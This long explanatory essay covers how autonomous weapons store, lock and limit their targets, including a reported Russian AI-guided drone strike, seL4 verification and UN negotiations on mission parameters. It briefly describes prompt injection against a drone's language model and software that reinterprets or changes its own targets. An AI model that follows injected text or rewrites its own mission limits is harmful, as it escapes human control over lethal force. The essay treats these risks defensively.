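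The answer changes if the drone is designed to look for another truck nearby when it loses the first, so that the flight isn't wasted. The drone then has a mode in which it selects its own targets, which makes it autonomous under both definitions even if it never uses that mode. A buyer should therefore ask what a weapon does after it loses its lock before accepting that it is semi-autonomous.

Next, suppose that a commander orders an attack on a convoy of 12 trucks that left a particular depot at six in the morning. This is very close to the chair's example of a formation, and the directive also allows a person to select a specific target group. The software may decide which truck to hit first, since the directive lets semi-autonomous weapons prioritise among selected targets. Because the weapon may hit any of the 12 trucks, the commander must be satisfied that every one is a lawful target.

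A convoy can also split up, or other vehicles can join it. The order does not cover an ambulance that joins on the road, but a drone given only the label "truck" and a stretch of road cannot identify which vehicles left the depot. The same problem arises with the hypothetical tank formation that Just Security describes, which has scattered by the time the drones arrive. Only some record of the individual tanks can then connect them to the formation that the commander saw.

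An order to attack "any tank in this field" describes a category. Under paragraph 25, the weapon falls within the definition, because the software decides which objects to engage. The directive leaves more room for argument, because a developer could say that the tanks in one small field are a specific target group that the operator selected by drawing a line around them.

This matters more the longer the time between the officer's last look at the field and the strike. A tank moving at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 330 metres in 30 seconds and about 13 kilometres in 20 minutes. If the weapon will strike within 30 seconds of the officer's look, only a tank that was already very close could drive in, and the officer would probably have seen it. The category then contains the same tanks as the group. After 20 minutes, the category could contain tanks from anywhere in the district, or none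 of the original ones. The developer's argument is therefore reasonable only for the short attack, and a reviewer who accepts it should insist on a time limit.

Anti-ship missiles are the hardest case, because three different orders can produce the same behaviour. A crew might choose an individual target, such as one frigate, and load a description that sets it apart from other ships. They might choose a specific group, such as an enemy squadron of five ships, and let the missile hit any of them. Or they might specify only a category, telling the missile to hit any warship it finds in a given area. In each case the missile arrives, compares several ships with its target record and flies into one of them, so somebody watching from a distance couldn't tell which order the crew had given.

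These choices differ in which hits would count as failures. If the crew chose the frigate, hitting the destroyer next to it is a failure. If they chose the squadron, hitting the destroyer is fine, but hitting a warship from another navy is a failure. If they chose any warship in the area, hitting any warship there is fine. The criteria for passing the weapon's tests ought to show which choice the developer had in mind, and a reviewer can ask to read them.

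### The dispute over "semi-autonomous"

Mark Gubrud, a physicist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, argued early on that the American label "semi-autonomous" could hide selection by machines. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Gubrud (2015) called the directive's definition of "autonomous" helpful because it avoids philosophical arguments about free will and is based on what the weapon does. But Gubrud objected that semi-autonomous weapons, including those meant to kill people, are exempt from the senior review and get "a green light for immediate development, acquisition, and use". If the label also covers missiles that sort through objects and select one, the weapons that most need the review may never have it.

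The main example in this argument was the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, or LRASM, which Lockheed Martin developed for the US military. In November 2014, John Markoff described one of its tests in The New York Times. A B-1 bomber had released the missile off southern California the year before. The crew directed it at first, but about halfway to a group of three ships it broke off communication, then picked one of them and struck it. Gubrud told the newspaper that the missile would operate autonomously when it searched for an enemy fleet.

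The Pentagon replied that LRASM was only semi-autonomous and that people were sufficiently involved in its targeting decisions. The developers would not explain how the missile selected a target, because that was classified. Paul Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the directive, said at the time that it was fair to ask whether the missile crossed the line from semi-autonomous to autonomous. In *Army of None* (2018), he agreed with the Pentagon, concluding that people choose the ship and that the missile uses its autonomy to avoid enemy defences on the way and to recognise the ship when it arrives.

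Any homing missile has to pick its target out of whatever its seeker detects. If that alone made a weapon autonomous, the term would cover most guided missiles of the past half-century, and a review designed for a few unusual weapons would have to deal with all of them. Like the Pentagon, the Council on Foreign Relations excludes fire-and-forget weapons and calls a weapon autonomous only if it selects and pursues targets independently.

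The general reply is right about missiles whose target record describes one particular ship, but it does not establish what LRASM did in the test. If the engineers would have counted a hit on either of the other two ships as a failure, a person had chosen the target and the missile recognised it. If a hit on any of the three would have passed, the missile chose the target. The public accounts do not include the pass criteria, so Scharre's conclusion is plausible but outsiders cannot confirm it.

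Gubrud's complaint about the process is stronger than the complaint about this missile. CSIS reports that by 2022 no part of the Defense Department had tried to take a weapon through the senior review, and treats this as evidence of how demanding the review is. But a demanding review also gives every developer a reason to describe its weapon as semi-autonomous, and DefenseScoop reports that the department has said little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons. Somebody outside the programme could check each written exemption against the target record and the pass criteria. This would take few resources and answer most of Gubrud's objection without requiring the department to publish anything secret.

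### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. Seven weeks later, The New York Times reported that software had been choosing the drone's target.

According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises that report, the operators had sent the drone to a specific petrol station. On the final stretch, the software was to pick the object to hit, and its developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building near the station and never reached a tank. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) adds that it hit a wall and scattered shrapnel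 over the area.

The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing type. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), another summary of the report, says it was flying in a group of about six, none sending radio signals. Ukrainian officials said Russia had been testing autonomous drones in the city since May. Bondar called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports more broadly that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop.

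Most of what is known about the drone comes from one side in the war. The accounts of the missing antenna, the radio silence, the route and the propane tanks all rest on the findings of Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and forensic investigators who examined the wreckage. New York Times reporters saw the remains of two similar drones and photographed the small computers inside, and Nvidia, which made the computers, confirmed the model. According to Meduza, the Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

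A missing antenna and radio silence are good evidence that no pilot was steering at the end. They are weaker evidence that software chose the target, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates could show the same signs. The claim that software chose the target depends on what the investigators say they found in the drone's code.

If their account is right, the operators selected a place, and the software was to select an object there. One could argue that the petrol station was the target and the propane tank only the point to aim at, as a ship's engine room might be for a missile. The newcomer question here is whether the drone would have attacked a lorry carrying propane if one had been parked across the street. If nothing confined the software to the station, it probably could have, and then the operators had chosen a category of object near a point on the map. The drone would then be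 a lethal autonomous weapon system under paragraph 25. It would probably also count as autonomous under the American directive, unless the station itself qualifies as the individual target.

The drone killed three people because it flew into a wall, which neither label explains. It might have hit the same wall if a pilot had marked a particular tank before the final approach. A pilot's choice would not have made the attack lawful either, since a petrol station is normally a civilian object, and whoever attacks one has to show that it was serving a military purpose.

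## Recording the target so that the software cannot change or reread it

A person who picks out a tank chooses one machine in one place. The weapon stores only a target record, and any such record can also match other objects. The software determines what matches during the flight. The record can differ greatly from the person's choice, as it did in Zaporizhzhia if the Ukrainian investigators are right about the drone's software.

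Engineers can protect a record of the target well against changes, but they are much less able to prevent the software from coming to interpret it differently. The form of the record is therefore important, because it determines how much interpretation the software has to do.

### What each kind of record fixes

Coordinates specify a point on the earth's surface but don't identify what is there. They work for a bridge or a bunker, but for a lorry only while it stays parked. Their meaning hardly changes during a flight, because software doesn't have to decide how closely one latitude resembles another. But it does depend on conventions that the numbers alone don't show. A latitude written as 31.30 may mean 31.30 degrees or 31 degrees and 30 minutes, which are 22 kilometres apart. Maps also use different datums, which are models of the earth's shape and position, and the same coordinates can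 refer to places hundreds of metres apart on two of them. A complete record includes the format, the datum, the height and the zero level from which the height is measured.

With a laser designator, a soldier or an aircraft crew points a laser at the object, and the weapon steers towards the reflected light. The weapon stores only the pulse code that distinguishes this laser from others. The spot of light serves as the record of the target, and a person controls it until impact. If the soldier moves the spot to another vehicle, the software follows it as intended, so the change of target is a human decision. The spot does not always mark the target reliably. Part of the beam can spill past a small target onto the wall behind it, smoke can block it, and two teams can use the same code by mistake. Aircraft often rely on a camera tracker to hold the laser on a moving vehicle, so the spot is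 then only as reliable as the tracker.

A stored image records how the target looked from one side, at one moment, through one kind of camera. A picture of a tank usually contains little that distinguishes that tank from others of the same model, so the software could match the image to an identical tank parked next to the target.

A class label such as "tank" specifies nothing about the individual object. Which objects the label covers depends on the classifier, the software that sorts pictures into categories, and specifically on its weights, the millions of numbers it learned from labelled examples. Two weapons that both carry the label "tank" can therefore accept different objects if their weights differ.

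None of these kinds of record shows what people are using the object for. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to purely civilian use before the strike. The record still matches the bus, but the bus is no longer a lawful target. For this reason, the ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. That would help because a tank doesn't switch to civilian use, although its crew can still surrender.

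### How a stored image comes to show something else

A tank looks different from the side and from behind, and it grows in the camera's view as the drone approaches. Software that compared every frame with the original picture would soon lose the tank, so many trackers update the picture as they go. A simple tracker finds the patch of each new frame that best matches the stored picture and blends a little of that patch into the stored picture. If the new patch makes up a share *a* of each blend, the original's share after *n* frames is (1 − *a*)ⁿ. With *a* at 5 percent and 30 frames a second, the original makes up 21 percent of the stored picture after one second and 1 percent after three.

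Suppose the tank is driving along a hedge. The patch always includes some hedge around the edges. Each match is off by about a pixel, so the next stored picture contains slightly more hedge. Then the tank passes slowly behind a tree. For a second or two the best match is mostly leaves, which also go into the stored picture. When the tank reappears, the software keeps tracking the tree. An operator watching the match score would have seen good tracking throughout, because every frame looked almost exactly like the one before.

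This is a very pure case of reinterpretation, because nobody has changed the order to hit the tank. Computer-vision researchers have long known about the problem. *The Template Update Problem*, a 2004 paper by Iain Matthews, Takahiro Ishikawa and Simon Baker, describes it and proposes keeping the first picture and using it to correct the updated one.

A weapon would need to store two pictures to do the same. The one that the person approved stays locked, and the software works on a copy that it may update. Once the copy stops resembling the approved picture, a good match between the copy and the camera view no longer counts as permission to strike. This rule will also end some attacks on the right tank, because a tank that turns around stops resembling its approved picture.

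### When "vehicle" includes an ambulance

A classifier gives each object a score for every category it has learned. If it has only three categories, such as "vehicle", "building" and "background", it has to divide 100 percent among them, whatever is in the picture. An ambulance might score 94 percent as a vehicle. That classification is correct, but the person who chose the label was thinking of army lorries and did not specify them.

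Training data can make this kind of mismatch more likely. COCO, a widely used public collection of labelled photographs, has categories for cars, buses and trucks but none for ambulances, so software trained only on COCO cannot report that it has found one. A military developer would normally add its own pictures, and a buyer should ask which categories they cover, and especially which protected objects have their own category.

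In this example the label was too broad from the start, and a careful operator could have discovered that before launch. A label's meaning can also change after launch. Suppose the label is "army lorry", and the software accepts anything above 80 percent and treats its own confident results as new training examples. On the way it sees a large van in a convoy, scores it at 91 percent and learns from it. An ambulance on the same chassis, which would have scored 60 percent that morning, now scores 85, so the software accepts it as a target even though the stored label and the threshold are unchanged.

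A software update between missions can also change what a label covers, and the change is harder to notice. For example, developers might retrain a classifier to recognise tanks under netting, and the new version might also accept tarpaulin-covered hay trailers that the old one rejected. Approval of a label should therefore name the classifier version and the threshold. It should also be based on something a person can inspect, such as a sheet of borderline pictures, including ambulances, sorted by whether the software accepts them.

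### Orders in ordinary language

With language models, the target can also be recorded as a sentence. In February 2026, Wired reported on a demonstration by Scout AI, an American defence start-up, in which the company's system received an order in plain English to destroy a blue truck near an airfield. A large language model turned the order into a plan and passed instructions to smaller models on a ground vehicle and on drones. One of the drones found the truck and blew it up. The demonstration shows that the method can work on a range with a truck that the company had put there, but not how often the software would pick the wrong truck on a road with traffic.

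"The blue truck east of the airfield" is ambiguous. There may be two blue trucks, or the one the commander saw may look grey under cloud. A driver given that order would call back and ask. A language model can also ask, but it may instead pick the more likely truck and proceed.

The software must first recognize the spoken order correctly. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a speech-recognition transcript of the September talks in Geneva, repeatedly renders the abbreviation LAWS as "loss", even though the talks took place in a conference hall with microphones. Language models also receive orders and other text through the same channel. If a drone's model reads text from messages or camera images, it can follow a sentence in one of them as if it were the commander's order, and the software has no fully reliable way to distinguish the two.

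The safest arrangement is to let the language model draft the target record but keep the model separate from the weapon. The model proposes an object, and the commander sees the camera picture with a box around one truck and the truck's position on the map. If the commander confirms it, the picture and position go into the weapon as the target record, and the commander's original sentence goes into a log for any later investigation. The commander has then selected an individual truck, however the original sentence was worded.

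If the drones instead receive the sentence and look for the truck themselves, the sentence is the record of the target. The drones interpret it after the commander's last look, and whether anyone selected a particular truck depends on how many objects fit the sentence.

### From confirmation to locked memory

First, the operator checks the target stored in the weapon. The weapon has to send back its own copy, because the copy on the operator's tablet may differ from it. Coordinates should appear as a point on a map that also shows friendly troops, which would have given the controller in Afghanistan in 2001 a chance to notice that he had sent his own position. If the target is stored as a picture, the weapon should send the picture back with a box around the object. If it is stored as a label, the weapon should show every object in view that the software accepts under that label.

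People stop reading such screens if they have to confirm hundreds. In its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS asked states for "understandable human-machine interfaces" and for measures against automation bias, the tendency to trust whatever a machine proposes. A tester can measure this bias by adding wrong targets to a rehearsal and counting how many the operators approve.

After confirmation, only a person with the authority to choose targets should be able to write to the record. The weapon can enforce this by accepting changes only with a cryptographic key that such a person holds, for example on a card. Technicians have separate keys that let them update the navigation software but not the target record. A buyer should ask for a list of every person and device that can write to the target record, including the maker's service tools and any test ports, which are easy to overlook.

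Signing the mission data lets the weapon detect changes made in transit or in storage. The planning computer first calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the data. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash is 256 binary digits long, and altering a single digit of a coordinate changes about half of them. The authorised person's key then turns the hash into a signature. The weapon holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot produce them. An intruder who breaks into the weapon therefore cannot forge a new order. However, one who takes over the checking program can skip the check, so the software needs protection too.

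One signature has to cover the target and the whole engagement envelope. If they had separate signatures, somebody could combine the target from one order with the time limit from another, and both signatures would still be valid. The signed data should also include the weapon's serial number and an expiry time, because otherwise an old order stays valid indefinitely and works in any weapon of the type. Memory can also change by accident when radiation or a failing chip flips a bit, and one flipped bit in a coordinate may shift the recorded position by a centimetre or a thousand kilometres. The weapon should therefore check the signature when it receives the data and again shortly before terminal guidance.

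Secure boot applies the same method to the software. When the weapon powers up, a small program in permanent memory checks the signature on the next program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on until the guidance software is running. If a check fails, the weapon does not start. The chain has to include the file of learned weights. If developers treat that file as data and leave it out, anyone who can replace it can change what the weapon recognizes as a tank without changing the code. Secure boot must also reject outdated versions, because they may contain faults and still carry the maker's signature. These checks reassure the weapon's owner that the approved software is running, but convincing a foreign inspector is much harder.

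The guidance software's weights have to stay fixed from launch to impact, because software that learns in flight can pass every check on the ground and change afterwards. An adaptive weapon might cope better with new camouflage, but ten minutes into the flight it would be running a version that nobody has tested or approved. Developers can get much of the benefit by bringing recordings back, retraining on the ground, and then testing and signing the result. That takes time, and in a war like Ukraine's, where both sides keep changing their equipment, the delay means fewer hits.

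Fixed weights don't stop all learning. A tracker that updates its picture of the target is learning in a small way. Some detectors adjust their threshold to the amount of clutter in the scene, and a language model's answers depend on the conversation so far. A reviewer can find such changes by asking what the software carries over from one frame to the next and which of those items affect what counts as a match.

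The last protection is to keep the target record in memory that the guidance software can read but not change. The software reads the record many times a second and never needs to write to it. The processor's memory management unit can enforce this limit by checking each access against a table of permissions. If the guidance software tries to write to the record, the hardware blocks the attempt and hands control to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Faults in the guidance software then cannot damage the record. But the kernel fills in the table of permissions, and the Linux kernel, which many drones use, has tens of millions of lines of code. A single serious fault in that code could let an intruder rewrite the permissions and then the record.

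### seL4 and HACMS

The seL4 kernel, which had about 8,700 lines of C in 2009, was small enough for Gerwin Klein and colleagues to publish a proof that year that it was correct. The kernel controls access through capabilities, which are tokens that each specify an object, such as an area of memory, and what the holder may do with it. A program that has a capability to read the target record but none to write to it cannot change the record or give itself a stronger capability.

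Klein's team wrote a mathematical specification of how the kernel should respond to every request. They proved that the C code never does anything the specification rules out, and a program called Isabelle checked each step. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools. Testing and earlier use had revealed 16 defects in the code, and the attempt to prove it correct revealed another 144, which is a good reason to distrust a kernel that people have only tested.

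In 2011 the group added a proof of integrity, which means that a program cannot alter data it has no permission to write. A locked target record needs this property. The proof assumes that the processor behaves as its manual describes and that whoever sets up the system assigns the capabilities correctly. Many cameras write pictures to memory without going through the kernel. Unless additional hardware restricts where such a camera can write, it could overwrite the record despite the proof.

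DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried this kind of software on aircraft in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which began in 2012. It used a small quadcopter and the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. DARPA also hired specialists, known as a red team, to try to break in. At the start, the red team could have taken over the helicopter about as easily as a home Wi-Fi network, according to Kevin Hartnett's 2016 account in Quanta Magazine.

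The engineers then rebuilt the software in compartments, which seL4 kept apart on the helicopter's mission computer. Older software that nobody had proved correct, including the camera program, ran on Linux in its own compartment. This kept the job manageable because the team did not have to prove everything on board correct or rewrite it. In 2015 the red team had six weeks to attack the new version. DARPA's side let them start inside the camera's compartment, an advantage no real enemy could count on, but they failed to break out of it or interfere with the flying.

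One team's failure in six weeks would be modest evidence by itself, but it covers what the proof leaves out, such as how the engineers set up and connected the compartments. HACMS tested neither a weapon nor a target record, but the result applies to writing the record because the barrier that kept the attackers away from the flight controls would also keep guidance software away from a locked record.

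Protecting the record of the target does not protect the camera's reading. Attackers inside the camera's compartment could still have sent out false pictures. On a weapon, the seeker would occupy that compartment, and false pictures could lead the guidance system to the wrong object even if the record was intact and every signature valid.

### The clause on mission parameters

Diplomats in Geneva have tried to write a similar rule for all autonomous weapons. Under the December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS, states should ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" modify its own mission parameters unless a human intervenes. The rule also covers changes that the weapon makes by learning in real time. The draft does not define mission parameters, but they presumably include target types, duration, area and number of engagements, since the neighbouring clause deals with limits on these.

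*GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that participants in an online meeting on 28 January raised concerns about the word "significantly" and about the language on machine learning. In March, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots asked for "significant" to be removed from a related clause on reviewing modified weapons, to avoid "unnecessarily permissive interpretations".

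The critics have a point, because the significance of a change depends on the surroundings. Shifting an aim point by 20 metres makes no difference in an empty desert, but in a town it can move the strike from a barracks to a clinic. Somebody has to judge whether a change is significant, and this wording may leave that judgment to the weapon's software. But if the drafters had only deleted the word, the clause might have covered every correction in flight, including updates to the position of a moving tank.

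Two lists would solve this better than the phrase "not significantly", because memory permissions can enforce lists directly but cannot enforce a matter of degree. One list would name what the software may never change, such as the selected target, the permitted area, the deadline and the number of strikes. The other would name what it may change freely, such as route, speed and height.

By the summer of 2026 the clause was in paragraph 36 of the draft report. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the paragraph as including assurances that only a human can change the system's target and mission parameters, and urges states to keep it. The ICRC also wanted the measures listed there to stay as detailed as they were.

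By the time delegates debated the clause on 1 September, it was numbered 38(c) and used "substantially" instead of "significantly". According to the United Nations transcript, the parameters could not be "substantially modified" unless a human carried out or authorised the modification. An earlier version had applied only while a system was "active in an operational context", and Denmark welcomed the removal of that phrase. Without it, the clause also covers a system that modifies itself between missions.

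Israel wanted to replace the condition about a human with the words "in a way that would violate IHL" (international humanitarian law, the law of war). Its delegate argued that lawful updates may take place within limits defined in advance, with no person involved at the time. That is true, but the text already allowed this, at least on a natural reading, because a person who approves the limits beforehand has authorised the changes within them. Israel's version would also have removed the main protection. If a weapon switches from the enemy tank its operator chose and attacks another, it may well break no law of war, so Israel's wording would have allowed this.

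China feared that the clause would lead to constant human control and rule out reliable authorisation in advance. The United States called it problematic "from both a practical and legal perspective". The United Arab Emirates supported it as it stood.

Belgium thought the wording too weak because it let any human approve a change. A weapon could propose a change to its own mission, and an employee of the manufacturer could approve it. Belgium therefore asked for the words "a human operating the system". The list of people and devices that can write to the record addresses the same concern, and a contract can name them more precisely than a treaty could.

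The delegates also disagreed about whether states would have to follow the clause. The ICRC considered the measures in the paragraph a minimum, all of which applied to every autonomous weapon. Israel, Canada and Australia regarded them as possible ways to comply with the law, to be used as circumstances required. Pakistan warned against turning them into "a menu". The United Nations transcript for 3 September shows that the chair had by then moved the whole group of paragraphs into informal talks, where states settled the wording off the record.

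The clause became paragraph 36(d) of the report that the group adopted. The adopted report is the version to copy when citing the clause in a contract, since the drafts in circulation differ. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate said shortly before the adoption that 36(d) does not preclude autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has previously authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation".

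For navigation this is sensible, because a missile that flies around a hill has not changed its target. Self-protection is more difficult because it could mean dodging an interceptor, which only changes the route, or attacking the radar that guides the interceptor, which gives the weapon a target that nobody selected. Under Türkiye's reading, such an attack would be acceptable only if the authorised parameters already included such radars. A buyer should find out whether they do, because an operator who approves a strike on one bridge may not realise that a self-defence setting also allows attacks on such radars along the way.

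The clause binds nobody for now. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) notes that the adopted text no longer refers to design and development, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. These omissions matter here because engineers must build in a locked record during design, and investigators need traceable data to find out afterwards whether it stayed locked. Russia told a preparatory meeting later in September that states should decide the forms and methods of human control for themselves, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the review conference ended in November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, because of American and Russian opposition.

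Even a binding version would mainly address changes to a weapon's parameters. If the parameters specify "vehicle", the classifier could begin to accept ambulances without any change to them. The December wording on machine learning comes closest to covering this case, but a developer could argue that a classifier's weights are not mission parameters. A contract can cover it by listing the weights file, the threshold and the approved picture among the things the software may not change.

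The clause covers changes made by the system, so updates that people make between missions need a separate rule. Under the rule in the December draft, states should review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. On 3 September the United States said that it could not accept the version then under discussion, and Russia called it redundant and wanted to delete it. The United Kingdom pointed out that the review should assess whether people could still use the modified weapon lawfully, rather than, as drafted, whether the modification complied with the law of war.

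A buyer can require by contract that a new weights file suspends approval for every class label that depends on it until the borderline pictures have been run again and a person has reviewed what changed. The buyer can do this without waiting for diplomats to act.

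## Setting the limits of place, time, target type and number

A signature on the mission data protects the limits a person has loaded, even if they are too loose to be useful. If an officer permits strikes anywhere within 50 kilometres until midnight, the signature will keep those limits intact, but they will prevent almost nothing. Someone has to work out the right limits for each attack, and the main official texts leave that to its planners.

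Besides limits on time and area, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) mentions "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" but doesn't list any. The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS is more specific. It says states should restrict the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake on its own, so that the people responsible can anticipate and control its effects. Neither text gives a figure, and a universal one would make little sense because a time that is short over open ocean, such as ten minutes, is long above a city street.

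In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) complains that the directive explains how to get a weapon approved but offers little guidance on using it. Deveraux proposes a checklist that makes a unit set restrictions for each mission, and warns against sweeping constraints that would make the weapons hard to use. Setting restrictions for each mission is sensible for place and time, which differ with every attack. It is less convincing for target types, because software that confuses ambulances with army lorries will probably do so on every mission. A checklist also needs a rule that a blank field prevents launch. Otherwise the software may treat a missing end time as permission to continue indefinitely.

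### Area and height

An area limit protects people far from the target, such as villagers, friendly troops or anyone across a border, if the weapon goes wrong. It also reduces the number of objects the weapon could mistake for its target. A maximum height protects aircraft flying above it. A minimum height can protect people on the ground from a weapon meant for use in the air. For example, an interceptor that may strike only above 100 metres is not allowed to dive at a car.

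A satellite receiver with a clear view of the sky usually gives a position to within a few metres. Jamming can stop the receiver from getting a position, and spoofing can shift the position it reports by kilometres. Inertial navigation needs no outside signal, but its error grows throughout the flight.

Height is a little harder to measure. A barometer estimates it from air pressure, and near sea level an ordinary weather change of one hectopascal shifts the result by about eight metres. Whoever sets the limit also has to specify whether it means height above the sea or above the ground. A weapon 200 metres above the sea is only 50 metres above the top of a 150-metre hill.

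Software can keep an aircraft within a boundary that changes during the flight. Udinmwen (2026), in *How Airbus is using Starlink to control pilotless cargo helicopters*, reports that an unarmed helicopter can avoid newly restricted airspace. It flew five demonstrations for the US Army with a safety pilot who never touched the controls. A commander with a working link could use the same ability to remove a village from a weapon's permitted area after launch, but adding territory should need the same approval as the original area.

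### The margin inside the boundary

A weapon travels some distance while aborting, so it will cross the boundary unless it begins to abort before reaching it. That distance can take up a large share of the permitted area.

In this example, which uses invented figures, a weapon flies at 50 metres a second in a permitted area of 1,000 by 1,000 metres. Its calculated position may be wrong by 30 metres, so it may be that much closer to the edge than its software calculates. The weapon travels 25 metres in the half second between measuring its position and acting on it. Stopping the attack, for example by turning away, takes another 100 metres. The margin is therefore 30 + 25 + 100 = 155 metres.

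This margin applies on every side, which leaves a usable square of 1,000 − 2 × 155 = 690 metres a side. Its area is 476,100 square metres, or 48 percent of the original 1,000,000.

For a square with side *L*, position error *e*, speed *v*, delay *d* and stopping distance *s*, the margin is *m* = *e* + *vd* + *s*, and the share of the area that remains is (1 − 2*m*/*L*)². The share falls quickly as the delay grows:

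| Delay | Margin on each side | Side of usable square | Area remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 155 m | 690 m | 48% |
| 1 s | 180 m | 640 m | 41% |
| 2 s | 230 m | 540 m | 29% |
| 5 s | 380 m | 240 m | 6% |
| 7.4 s | 500 m | 0 m | 0% |

A drone that finds its position by comparing the ground below with stored satellite pictures could wait several seconds for a match over a snow-covered field.

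The 155-metre margin takes up a larger share of a smaller area. It covers only 12 percent of a square five kilometres wide, but all of a square 310 metres wide. A commander who wants a very small area therefore needs a slower weapon, or one that stops in a shorter distance.

Whoever supplies the figure of 30 metres also needs to explain what it means. If it means that the error stays within 30 metres 95 percent of the time, one measurement in 20 exceeds the allowance. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the buyer wants only one in a million to exceed the allowance, the allowance has to rise to about 75 metres. The usable square then shrinks to 600 metres a side, and 36 percent of the area remains. Spoofing errors don't follow a normal distribution, and no sensible margin covers an error of several kilometres. The weapon has to detect spoofing another way, such as by comparing the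 satellite position with the inertial one and stopping if they differ too much.

The margin keeps the weapon inside the square, but its fragments may still land outside. If they can injure people 200 metres away, a strike at the edge of the usable square endangers anyone up to 45 metres outside the permitted area, even with no position error. The commander therefore has to draw the square further from the village.

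### Start and end times

An end time limits how old a person's knowledge of the scene can be when the weapon strikes. Suppose an officer has just looked at a stretch of road and everything within three kilometres of it, and seen no civilians. A car at 60 kilometres an hour would need at least three minutes to reach the road from outside that area, so an end time three minutes away fits what the officer knows. If the strike could come an hour later, the officer would have to guess about traffic.

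A start time protects people who are due to leave before it, such as a friendly patrol or villagers in an agreed evacuation, but only if they leave on time. Somebody has to be able to postpone the attack if they run late. Otherwise, the weapon should not be launched until they have left.

Time is the easiest limit for a machine to measure. A cheap quartz clock with a typical error of 20 parts per million gains or loses less than two seconds a day. Human error is more likely to cause mistakes. In summer, 14:20 in Kyiv is 11:20 in Coordinated Universal Time, which armed forces often use for planning. If an operator enters a local deadline of 14:20 into a weapon set to universal time, the weapon will stay active for three extra hours. Adding a maximum flight time, such as 20 minutes from launch, would limit the overrun if the weapon stops at whichever limit comes first.

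The deadline also needs a margin. If the weapon must hit by 14:20:00 and its final dive takes eight seconds, it must not start the dive after 14:19:52.

### The number of strikes

A limit on the number of strikes prevents one mistake from turning into several. A drone that explodes on impact can strike only once, so the limit matters mainly for aircraft that carry several munitions and for groups of drones.

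Counting is simple on a single aircraft, as long as the counter records releases and not hits, because an aircraft that kept missing could otherwise go on attacking. Counting is harder for a group because the drones have to share a total. If ten drones have permission for three strikes between them, each needs data on the others' strikes, and jamming may cut the links that carry it. A commander can avoid the problem by choosing three of the drones before launch, authorising them to make one strike each, and using the others only to observe, but the group then loses a strike whenever the enemy shoots down one of the three.

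Suppose instead that all ten may strike, and each has a 5 percent chance of hitting the wrong thing. If their errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong hit is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. But the drones probably run the same software, so if one mistakes a tractor for a tank, all ten may. Strict limits on numbers are most valuable in that case, because additional drones provide no check on the first one.

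### Permitted target types

Limits on target type are meant to prevent a weapon from hitting the wrong sort of object within the permitted area and time. They depend on the weapon recognizing objects correctly, so they will sometimes fail. A commander or a treaty can reduce the risk by permitting only types whose appearance is a good guide to whether attacking them is lawful.

Under the law of war, an object can be a military objective because of its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank is one by nature. A hill or a bridge may become one because of its location, a hotel because an army intends to make it a headquarters, and a school because soldiers are firing from it. In each case, attacking the object must also offer a definite military advantage. A camera can often show that something is a tank, but it usually cannot show what an army intends to do with a hotel or whether the soldiers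 have since left the school.

The ICRC wants autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, but this rule would not prevent every mistaken attack. Many towns in Ukraine and Russia have an old Soviet tank on a plinth as a war memorial, and a weapon's software could well classify it as a military object.

According to the ICRC, the May and December 2025 drafts of the UN text contained such a restriction. The December wording was already looser, confining the weapons to a "defined perimeter" and to "military objects", without the words "by nature". That wording could cover anything the law allows an army to attack, in which case the restriction would have added nothing. By July 2026 the restriction was gone from the draft, and the ICRC asked states to restore it as a new paragraph, 36(b) bis.

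The ICRC's paper records the removal but gives no reason for it, and there seems to be no public explanation. One plausible motive is that the rule would stop autonomous weapons from attacking bridges, fuel depots and the civilian pickup trucks that soldiers on both sides drive in Ukraine. That is a real military disadvantage, but it would apply only to weapons that choose their own targets. An operator who sees soldiers loading ammunition into a pickup could still select that truck and send a guided weapon after it. A buyer who wants weapons that hit only human-selected targets would therefore lose little by adding the ICRC's rule, which is mainly useful as a backup if the weapon turns out to have a mode in which it chooses its own targets.

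The ICRC also proposes banning autonomous weapons that can be triggered by a person's presence. The organization finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The U.S. Department of Defense uses a similar distinction more narrowly, to decide which weapons need senior review. It exempts supervised defensive weapons only if they engage "materiel targets", meaning objects and not people. Developers may still build autonomous weapons for use against people, but those weapons must go through the review.

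### No people nearby

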